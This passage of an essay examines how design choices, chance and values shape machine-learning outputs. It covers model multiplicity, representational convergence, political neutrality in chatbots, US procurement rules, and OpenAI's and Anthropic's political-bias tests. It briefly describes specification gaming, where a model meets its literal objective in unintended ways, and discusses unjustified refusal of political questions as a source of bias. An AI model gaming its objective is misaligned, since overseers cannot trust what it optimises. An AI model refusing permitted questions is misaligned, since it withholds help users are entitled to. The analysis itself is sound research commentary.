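- Unexamined defaults, such as a cut-off of 0.5 that came with the software. Whoever set the default may have had a reason for it, but the user may never have thought about it.
- Chance, such as the random numbers from which a neural network's parameters start.
- Regularities in the world, such as the tendency of patients with low blood pressure and low oxygen to get worse.

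### Changing one choice at a time

Researchers can use a counterfactual test to measure how much a design choice affects a model's outputs. They change only that choice, retrain the model and compare the outputs. When Obermeyer and colleagues did this with the target variable of a health-care model, the share of Black patients in its highest-risk group nearly doubled.

Such a result is hard to interpret unless researchers know how much the outputs vary by chance. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ten language models that differed only in their random seed. They gave each model pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one with its opposite, and counted how often the model gave the stereotype the higher probability. On one set of pairs, the overall score varied by 3.94 percentage points between seeds, but the score for stereotypes about physical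 appearance varied by 19.44 points. A developer who trained one model on each of two data sets and saw a ten-point gap in that category could not tell whether the data had caused it.

The effect of one design choice can also depend on the others. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 further models trained on different mixtures of text. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the stereotype score by 3.70 points for one web collection and lowered it by 1.85 points for another. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) presents multiverse analysis as a way to deal with this, by rerunning an analysis under every combination of the plausible options. Ten decisions with two options each would require 1,024 models, which is practical for a small model of patient records but not for a large language model.

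### Models that score alike and behave differently

Even after people have chosen the data, the candidate rules and the loss function, training can often produce any of many different models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave very differently on data from other sources.

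D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a simple epidemic model with two parameters: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others at the start, and D, the number of days for which a person is infectious. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, so only this difference can be estimated from the first case counts. The rate is 0.2 if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But if almost everyone can catch the disease at the start, the largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), which is about 30% in the first version and 4.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting program began its search.

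"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports on 50 neural network image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A developer who saw only the ordinary test results could not have told which models coped better with pixelated images.

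The seed also affected how far language models relied on gender. The researchers trained five copies of the language model BERT on the same text, then trained each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They measured how strongly each model associated occupations with women or men, and compared this with the share of women in those occupations in the United States. The correlation was about 0.7 for some models and 0.3 for others, although all of them matched human similarity ratings about equally well. Nobody had decided that one model should rely on gender more than another, but the developers of a real product could still check for such differences before choosing which model to release.

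### How often equally accurate models disagree

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, define model multiplicity as the existence of equally accurate models for the same task that differ in how they work or what they predict. Two such models can disagree about a case only if at least one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that each misread 1% of digits can disagree about at most 2% of them, but two that are each wrong about 35% of defendants could disagree about as many as 70%.

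Marx, Calmon and Ustun (*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, 2019) proved a version of this limit and measured disagreement on the COMPAS data that ProPublica collected. Later researchers have studied other tasks. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, 2025) trained sets of 50 models on medical images, and almost all the models in each set had statistically indistinguishable accuracy. Singh and Castillo (*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, 2026) studied records from prisons in Catalonia, which since 2009 have used a program to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. Jain, Wang and colleagues (*Allocation Multiplicity*, 2025) simulated selecting patients for extra help, using a partly artificial version of the hospital data from Obermeyer and colleagues' study.

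| Task | Difference between the models | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs (D'Amour and colleagues) | Random seed | Average pair: 16% of ordinary images and 51% of images showing objects in unusual settings |
| Predicting reoffending from COMPAS data (Marx and colleagues) | Any simple scoring rule up to 1% less accurate than the best | Most different rule: 17% of people. People whose prediction could change: 44% |
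| Diagnosis from medical images (Lockfisch and colleagues) | Starting values of the last layer | Cases on which the 50 models were not unanimous: from 1.2% (blood cells) to 50% (breast ultrasound) |
| Predicting reoffending in Catalonia (Singh and Castillo) | Weights on the prisoners' features | Average pair among 78 models: 9% of people. No unanimity: about 30% |
| Selecting patients for extra help (Jain and colleagues) | Features, or only the order of the training data | Average pair: 5–8% with different features, 1–2% with a different order |

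The rates differ partly because they measure different things. Marx and colleagues searched for the rule that conflicted most with the best one, whereas two models drawn at random from a pool will usually agree more. Even so, the models in Catalonia agreed much more than they had to. By Singh and Castillo's formula, 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time could agree, on average, on as few as about 54% of people. These models agreed on 91%, because they mostly made the same errors, and they disagreed mainly about people close to the cut-off. Singh and Castillo suggest that agreement was higher because they accepted only models in which signs of rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's score and error rates were similar across groups. If they are right, requirements chosen for moral reasons also made the results depend less on which model was used.

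Jain and colleagues' results also suggest that chance can matter less than design. Changing the order of the data altered few selections, while changing the features altered several times as many. Between 15% and 30% of the patients who would go on to have enough chronic illnesses to qualify were not selected by any model in a set. Many other selections would have included just as many qualifying patients, and any two of them agreed, on average, about only 75% of people. But a hospital could identify those selections only once it knew who had become ill.

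More accurate models should disagree less, and larger networks sometimes reduce disagreement. Lockfisch and colleagues found that a larger network was 4.4 percentage points more accurate on breast ultrasounds and that the share of images with a unanimous diagnosis rose by 12.8 points. Black and colleagues warn that complex models can also disagree more, because random variation in training affects them more strongly. Lockfisch and colleagues found little overall change in agreement when the larger network was no more accurate.

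### Arbitrary choices and value choices

If a bank's model rejects a loan applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted, the bank cannot justify its choice of model by accuracy. The choice still need not reflect a value, because the developers may simply have kept the first model they trained.

Black and colleagues call a selection arbitrary if nobody considered it and random if someone deliberately left it to chance. Jain and colleagues prefer to call a model arbitrary only if it does not serve the decision-maker's purposes, so one of the best models is never arbitrary. Black and colleagues' definition is more useful here because it shows whether people considered a choice. Keeping the first model is usually arbitrary by that definition, and people need not have had a moral or social value in mind when they kept it.

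Sometimes more evidence breaks the tie. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease, again differing only in their random starting values, and found that performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. A clinic with such a camera has a purely epistemic reason to test the models on its own pictures and pick the best.

When no further test separates two models and the developers know that the models treat people differently, they need another reason for choosing one. Suppose two loan models are equally accurate, but one rejects twice as many creditworthy applicants from a minority group. A bank that knows this and keeps that model must have a reason other than accuracy, even if only that switching would be expensive. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Kim and colleagues, 2024) argues that American law should require companies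 to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models. Under such a duty, companies would also have to justify not looking.

Singh and Castillo propose a rule for choosing among their models that openly relies on a value, namely that doubt should favour the defendant. Each prisoner gets the lowest risk score from any of the models. In the test year, this rule wrongly flagged 27.8% of people who did not reoffend, compared with 43.0% for the researchers' basic models, but it missed 31.1% of those who did reoffend, compared with 17.0%. The average accuracy across the two groups was almost the same, at 70.6% for the rule and 70.0% for the basic models, so the case for the rule depends mainly on which errors are worse.

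A choice among equally accurate models is a value choice when the people choosing know that the models differ in ways that matter, or avoid finding out whether they do. Otherwise, the choice may be arbitrary.

### Whether models come to represent the world alike

Before a neural network produces an output, it turns the input into lists of numbers called representations. Two networks represent photographs similarly if they place the same photographs close together. One way to measure this similarity is to find a photograph's nearest neighbours in each network and count how many the two sets share.

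*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, proposes that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality" as they become more capable, even when they learn from different data or different media, such as images and text. If so, regularities in the world may increasingly outweigh differences between designers.

Researchers dispute how much networks converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, corrects similarity scores for networks' width and depth, which can raise the scores by chance. After the correction, larger models were still more alike in which inputs they placed close together, but the trend towards a shared overall arrangement largely disappeared. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues reply that the correction itself may have removed that trend.

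Some of the similarity between models may come from network design. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. But *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) used a different measure and found almost no similarity between untrained models.

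Experiments on small models provide evidence for several causes of similarity between networks' representations. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) found that pairs of networks developed more similar representations when they shared more training examples. They also trained networks on identical images labelled for different combinations of shape, colour and digit, and the representations became more similar as the tasks did. A shared world can also make representations more similar. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), models trained on entirely different tasks within the same artificial world developed similar representations of it. However, *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes networks with different training histories that reached almost the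 same accuracy at reading digits (98.73% and 98.69%) but kept measurably different representations.

### Shared errors and shared metaphors

Language models from different companies also produce similar outputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company. Random choice is a low baseline, however, because both people and models choose some wrong options more often than others.

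*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, though the comparison is rough.

Shared errors could affect who gets a job. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If each firm had ranked the applicants independently at random, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, so the difference may not all be due to error.

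*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that 25 models given an open-ended request for a metaphor about time mostly compared it to a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models. "River" appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the rest used many less common metaphors, with no second large group. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The original researchers had counted two answers as alike if their similarity score passed a threshold, but 20% to 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas also passed it. Pairs of answers to the same request still passed two to three times as often, so some unexplained similarity remained. Neither team compared the models with people, who might also often compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues could make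 the answers more varied by changing the prompt, so a model's users can also influence how varied its answers are.

### A shared world or shared methods

If models give similar outputs because they have all learned the same facts, their designers' values make little difference to those outputs. The outputs may instead be similar because developers use much the same web text, network designs and later training. Those choices could then matter a great deal, but their influence would be hard to see because every developer had made the same ones. For example, if every hospital trained its model to predict the cost of care, the models would give similar results, and all of them would underestimate how ill Black patients were.

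Both explanations are probably right about different outputs. Any good model of patient records should learn that very low oxygen is dangerous. But when a model learns to call time a river, it learns this from how people write, not from any fact about time. Similarly, Yahia and colleagues found that models tended to favour a stereotype more strongly when its words occurred together more often in the training text, and that frequency may or may not reflect a fact about the people described. Errors that models share are also better explained by shared data and methods than by a shared world, although misleading evidence could lead independent learners to the same mistake.

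Nobody has fully separated the two causes in large models because the models' training data overlap so much. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that models could converge on the same statistical patterns in their observations without representing a single underlying reality.

Even if all networks represented data in exactly the same way, those representations would not determine many of the outputs. Two networks could represent every patient identically, and one could rank the patients by future cost while the other ranked them by future illness, because someone would still have to choose what to rank them by.

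### Determining, limiting and influencing

Value choices do not determine outputs. When Lockfisch and colleagues trained 50 models with the same choices, the models agreed unanimously on only half of a set of breast ultrasounds. When Jain and colleagues trained models on different features, an average pair still made the same decision for 92% to 95% of patients. Counting the random seed as a choice would not show that values determine outputs, even though the data, the program and the seed together fix the output, because people rarely pick a seed based on anything they value.

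Some design choices limit the outputs. If developers put potassium readings of 5.5 and 7.0 in the same bin, no random seed will produce a model that can distinguish them. If they train a model to predict cost, retraining it on the same target will not make it rank patients by illness. Whether such a limit reflects a moral or social value depends on what the developers needed to justify the choice. They may be able to justify a bin on statistical grounds alone, but not the choice between cost and illness.

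Other choices only influence the outputs. The size of their effect has to be measured case by case and may be close to zero, and the effect may not be the one the designers wanted. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on a mixture of text with and without Reddit. Removing Reddit moved the scores for gender stereotypes closer to neutral on both of their tests, but it moved the scores for racial stereotypes in opposite directions on the two tests. A developer who removed Reddit to make a model fairer would have changed its outputs because of a value, but could not be sure that the model was fairer.

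## Whether a system can be made neutral

Developers who leave Reddit in a model's training text to avoid taking sides have still decided what the model learns from. People who ask developers to be neutral may want any of three things:

- No values at work. Nobody relied on a moral, social or political value in building the system.
- Equal treatment. The system handles rival views alike, for example by arguing either side of a dispute equally well.
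- Deference. The system follows the values of its user or of the public, not those of its developers.

These senses of neutrality can conflict. Suppose a user who has said they are a socialist asks a chatbot whether the minimum wage should rise, and 70% of the public thinks it should. A chatbot that treats both sides equally gives each the same space. One that defers to the user answers as a socialist would, and one that defers to the public leans towards yes. None of them is neutral in the first sense, having no values at work, because fairness between views and respect for other people's judgement are themselves moral or political values. If value choices are unavoidable, no system can be neutral in that sense, but a system could still treat views equally or defer to people.

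### Four proposals and one design choice

Philosophers have proposed several ways to manage values that nobody can remove. A good way to test these proposals is to apply them to the choice between predicting cost and predicting illness in the health-care model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

Gerhard Schurz proposes making conclusions conditional on values. The developers would tell the hospital that if it wants to reduce spending, it should predict cost, and if it wants to help the sickest patients, it should predict the number of chronic conditions. They would vouch for the link between aim and method, and the hospital would choose the aim, much as a doctor chooses the threshold when a model reports a probability. But the hospital can run only one programme, so somebody still has to choose. The developers can also offer only the options they think of, so a hospital that heard only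 about total cost and avoidable cost would not learn that it could predict the number of chronic conditions instead.

Wendy Parker's approach, epistemic projection, limits values to the framing of the question. Once the hospital has decided to look for the patients who will be most ill next year, the choice between cost and chronic conditions depends on which measure tracks illness better, and medical records can help to settle that. But "most ill" is vague. One patient may have five mild conditions and another a single severe one. Unless the developers keep asking the hospital how to settle such cases, they will frame part of the question themselves.

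A third proposal is disclosure, in which developers publish their choices and the reasons for them. Sterkenburg suggests that people can expose values more easily if they also recognise the epistemic reasons for design choices. For example, if the documentation gives a statistical reason for every choice that has one, readers can see which choices need another kind of reason. A hospital that read "this model predicts cost" would know to question that choice, but not how it affected Black patients. Researchers discovered the effect only by training other models.

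Rune Nyrup's *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that disclosing value judgements after the fact works well only for the way developers formulate the problem, which includes the choice of target. Disclosure works less well for inductive risk and for specification gaming, in which a system meets its literal objective in a way its designers did not intend. For example, the model might learn to rank patients partly by which clinic entered their data, because some clinics bill more. The developers could not disclose this if they did not know about it.

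The fourth proposal is to judge by context which values are legitimate. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* finds two common ways of deciding this in machine learning. Some people approve or reject particular values, such as fairness. Others judge values by their consequences, which for many engineers means allowing any value that does not reduce performance. The paper argues that any such strategy must at least produce systems that are adequate for their context. It builds on Parker's idea that a model must suit its purpose, its users, the method and the background circumstances, as well as represent its subject well enough. By this standard, whether cost is a good target depends on what the programme is for. The paper also applies the standard to demographic parity, which requires equal outcomes across groups. This may be a bad rule for diagnosis, because some diseases are more common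 in some groups.

Judging a system by its adequacy for a purpose does not help much when the purpose is in dispute. The paper favours an approach to fairness whose clear purpose is to promote social justice, but a programme designed only to cut spending has a clear purpose too. The paper accepts that people sometimes have reason to reject a purpose outright, but they need a moral argument to do so.

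Under any of these proposals, someone still has to choose between saving money and helping the sickest. The proposals can make the hospital aware of this choice, which is an improvement if the hospital has the right to make it and understands the options.

### Approximating political neutrality

A hospital can at least state what its model is for. A chatbot's users have many different purposes and disagree about politics, so its developers cannot simply ask them which values to assume. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They give several reasons why no system can fully achieve it:

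- The ideal itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility.
- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are political positions too.
- Taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can fully check for neutrality, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden.
- Training data and human feedback contain biases, and a model's answers vary by chance. For example, a chatbot that recommended each of two parties half the time would be neutral on average, but every user who asked would get a partisan answer.

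The first reason rules out value-free neutrality, but someone who already accepts tolerance can still consistently favor equal treatment. Fisher and colleagues allow that some forms of neutrality may be possible on those terms. The point about the stronger side concerns effects. Most people would call a referee neutral for applying the same rules to both teams, even though the stronger team usually wins.

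Fisher and colleagues adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and describe eight techniques for approximating it.

| Technique | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer. | It may withhold something important, such as what a minority's rights are. |
| Avoidance | The system gives related facts without answering. | The facts may confuse users or seem to endorse a view. |
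| Reasonable pluralism | The system presents all reasonable views. | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable. |
| Output transparency | The system labels a biased answer as biased. | The answer may still do harm. |
| Uniform neutrality | The system responds alike whoever asks and whichever side the topic concerns. | It cannot adapt to individual users. |
| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors each user's own leaning. | It may reinforce that leaning. |
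| System transparency | Developers document the system's leanings. | Users may be swayed even when they know about the leanings. |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different leanings compete. | Users may get contradictory answers. |

The eight techniques approximate different ideals, although the word "approximation" suggests a single one. Uniform neutrality approximates equal treatment by ignoring who is asking, whereas reflective neutrality depends on who is asking and approximates deference to that user. Developers have to choose between these ideals before they can say which technique comes closer.

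The researchers also classified the answers of several models available in early 2025. On general political opinions, GPT-4o presented several views 99.3% of the time, while the Chinese model R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers. On 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, GPT-4o answered directly 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in 16.7%. Fisher and colleagues counted direct answers as the desired behaviour for these questions because they decided that universal rights need no balancing. Many people would agree, but this is a political judgement, and the models' scores depend on it.

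### American rules for government purchases

The United States has made a version of neutrality a condition of selling language models to its government. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which tells agencies to buy only models that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
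- Ideological neutrality. Models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find out about them.

The exceptions involve deference and disclosure. A vendor can satisfy the second principle by disclosing ideological judgements, for instance by publishing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation.

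Some of the order's complaints do not depend on a political view. For example, anyone who wants accurate pictures could object to an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. But the order also counts incorporating concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI, and it names no dogma from the other side of politics, so it does not treat rival views equally. Its ban on intentional encoding also does not cover political leanings that a model picks up from web text without anyone planning it.

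The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* in December 2025. The guidance repeats the two principles but omits the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may also ask for more, including system prompts, details of content filters and bias test results. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance lapses after two years unless OMB decides otherwise. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

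In late October 2026 the order and the guidance still applied, but agencies were writing them into contracts differently. In March the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, had proposed a clause that repeated the ban on ideological judgements. The law firm Baker Botts objected that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure, and that the government would test models with undisclosed benchmarks.

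*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause drops the ban and asks vendors for "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking to follow. The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo that requires compliance with the White House directives and provides template contract language.

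### Developers' tests of even-handedness

Two developers published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A language model grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

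- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than its earlier models. Strongly charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations are not about politics. If one response in 100 were political, the rate among political responses could be up to 1%.

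Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' health-care policy, and the other for an essay defending the Republicans'. The main measure, even-handedness, is whether the two answers are similarly helpful, deep and well supported by evidence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Two further measures are how often a model acknowledges opposing views (46% for Opus 4.1 and 31% for Llama 4) and how often it refuses (5% for Opus 4.1 and 9% for Llama 4).

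All these models now have successors, but researchers still use the method. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applies Anthropic's grading rules to other languages and finds that a model's neutrality varies with the language of the prompt.

### Judgements built into the tests

Both companies had to decide what to count as bias. OpenAI counts an unjustified refusal as bias, whereas Fisher and colleagues list refusal among the ways to approximate neutrality. Anthropic rewards a model for giving similarly strong evidence on both sides. But if most research on a question points one way, an accurate model will give one side better evidence and may lose points for it. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints", so someone has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate.

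The choice of topics also matters. OpenAI took many of its topics from the platforms of the main American parties, and Anthropic also focused on American politics. The tests may therefore barely cover views that neither party holds. Anthropic weighted every pair equally, but notes that an ideal test might give more weight to topics that matter more to the public.

Language models did the grading in both tests. In Anthropic's, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed about even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. The models could agree and still be wrong, since they followed the same instructions and may share assumptions. They disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user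 had asked. Whether such an answer counts as neutral depends on the definition of neutrality used in grading.

Other researchers start from different definitions:

- *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) requires articles to present significant views proportionally and not to exaggerate fringe ones. If 90% of experts held one view, proportional coverage could give it nine paragraphs out of ten, while equal coverage would give it five.
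- *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) asks people with opposing positions whether they approve of an answer. It points out that nobody has argued that the midpoint of a political test, or the spread of public opinion, is neutral.
- *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) sets a different standard for each type of prompt and does not claim that its definitions are the best. *NewsBench* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which a one-sided essay can be neutral if the user asked for one, but not if the user asked an open question.

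The companies also have an interest in the results. Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic publicised its model's neutrality while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". A month later, OMB's guidance gave tests with pairs of political prompts as an example of evidence agencies could request from vendors. A company that designs such a test and uses its own model's score to win contracts has a reason to choose a definition of neutrality that suits the model.

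Tests of this kind are still useful. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that politically biased models can change users' opinions, even when users know about the bias. A test doesn't have to define perfect neutrality to detect a model that writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. Replacing Anthropic's grader would have to change the scores a great deal to close the gap between 66% and 97%, though the gap between 94% and 97% means little. A shared test would also make it harder for each company to pick the definition that most favors its own model.

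Publishing an evaluation makes its built-in judgements easier to challenge. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so a critic who prefers proportional coverage can rewrite the instructions and grade the models again. Vendors could not have done this with the undisclosed benchmarks in the GSA's March draft.
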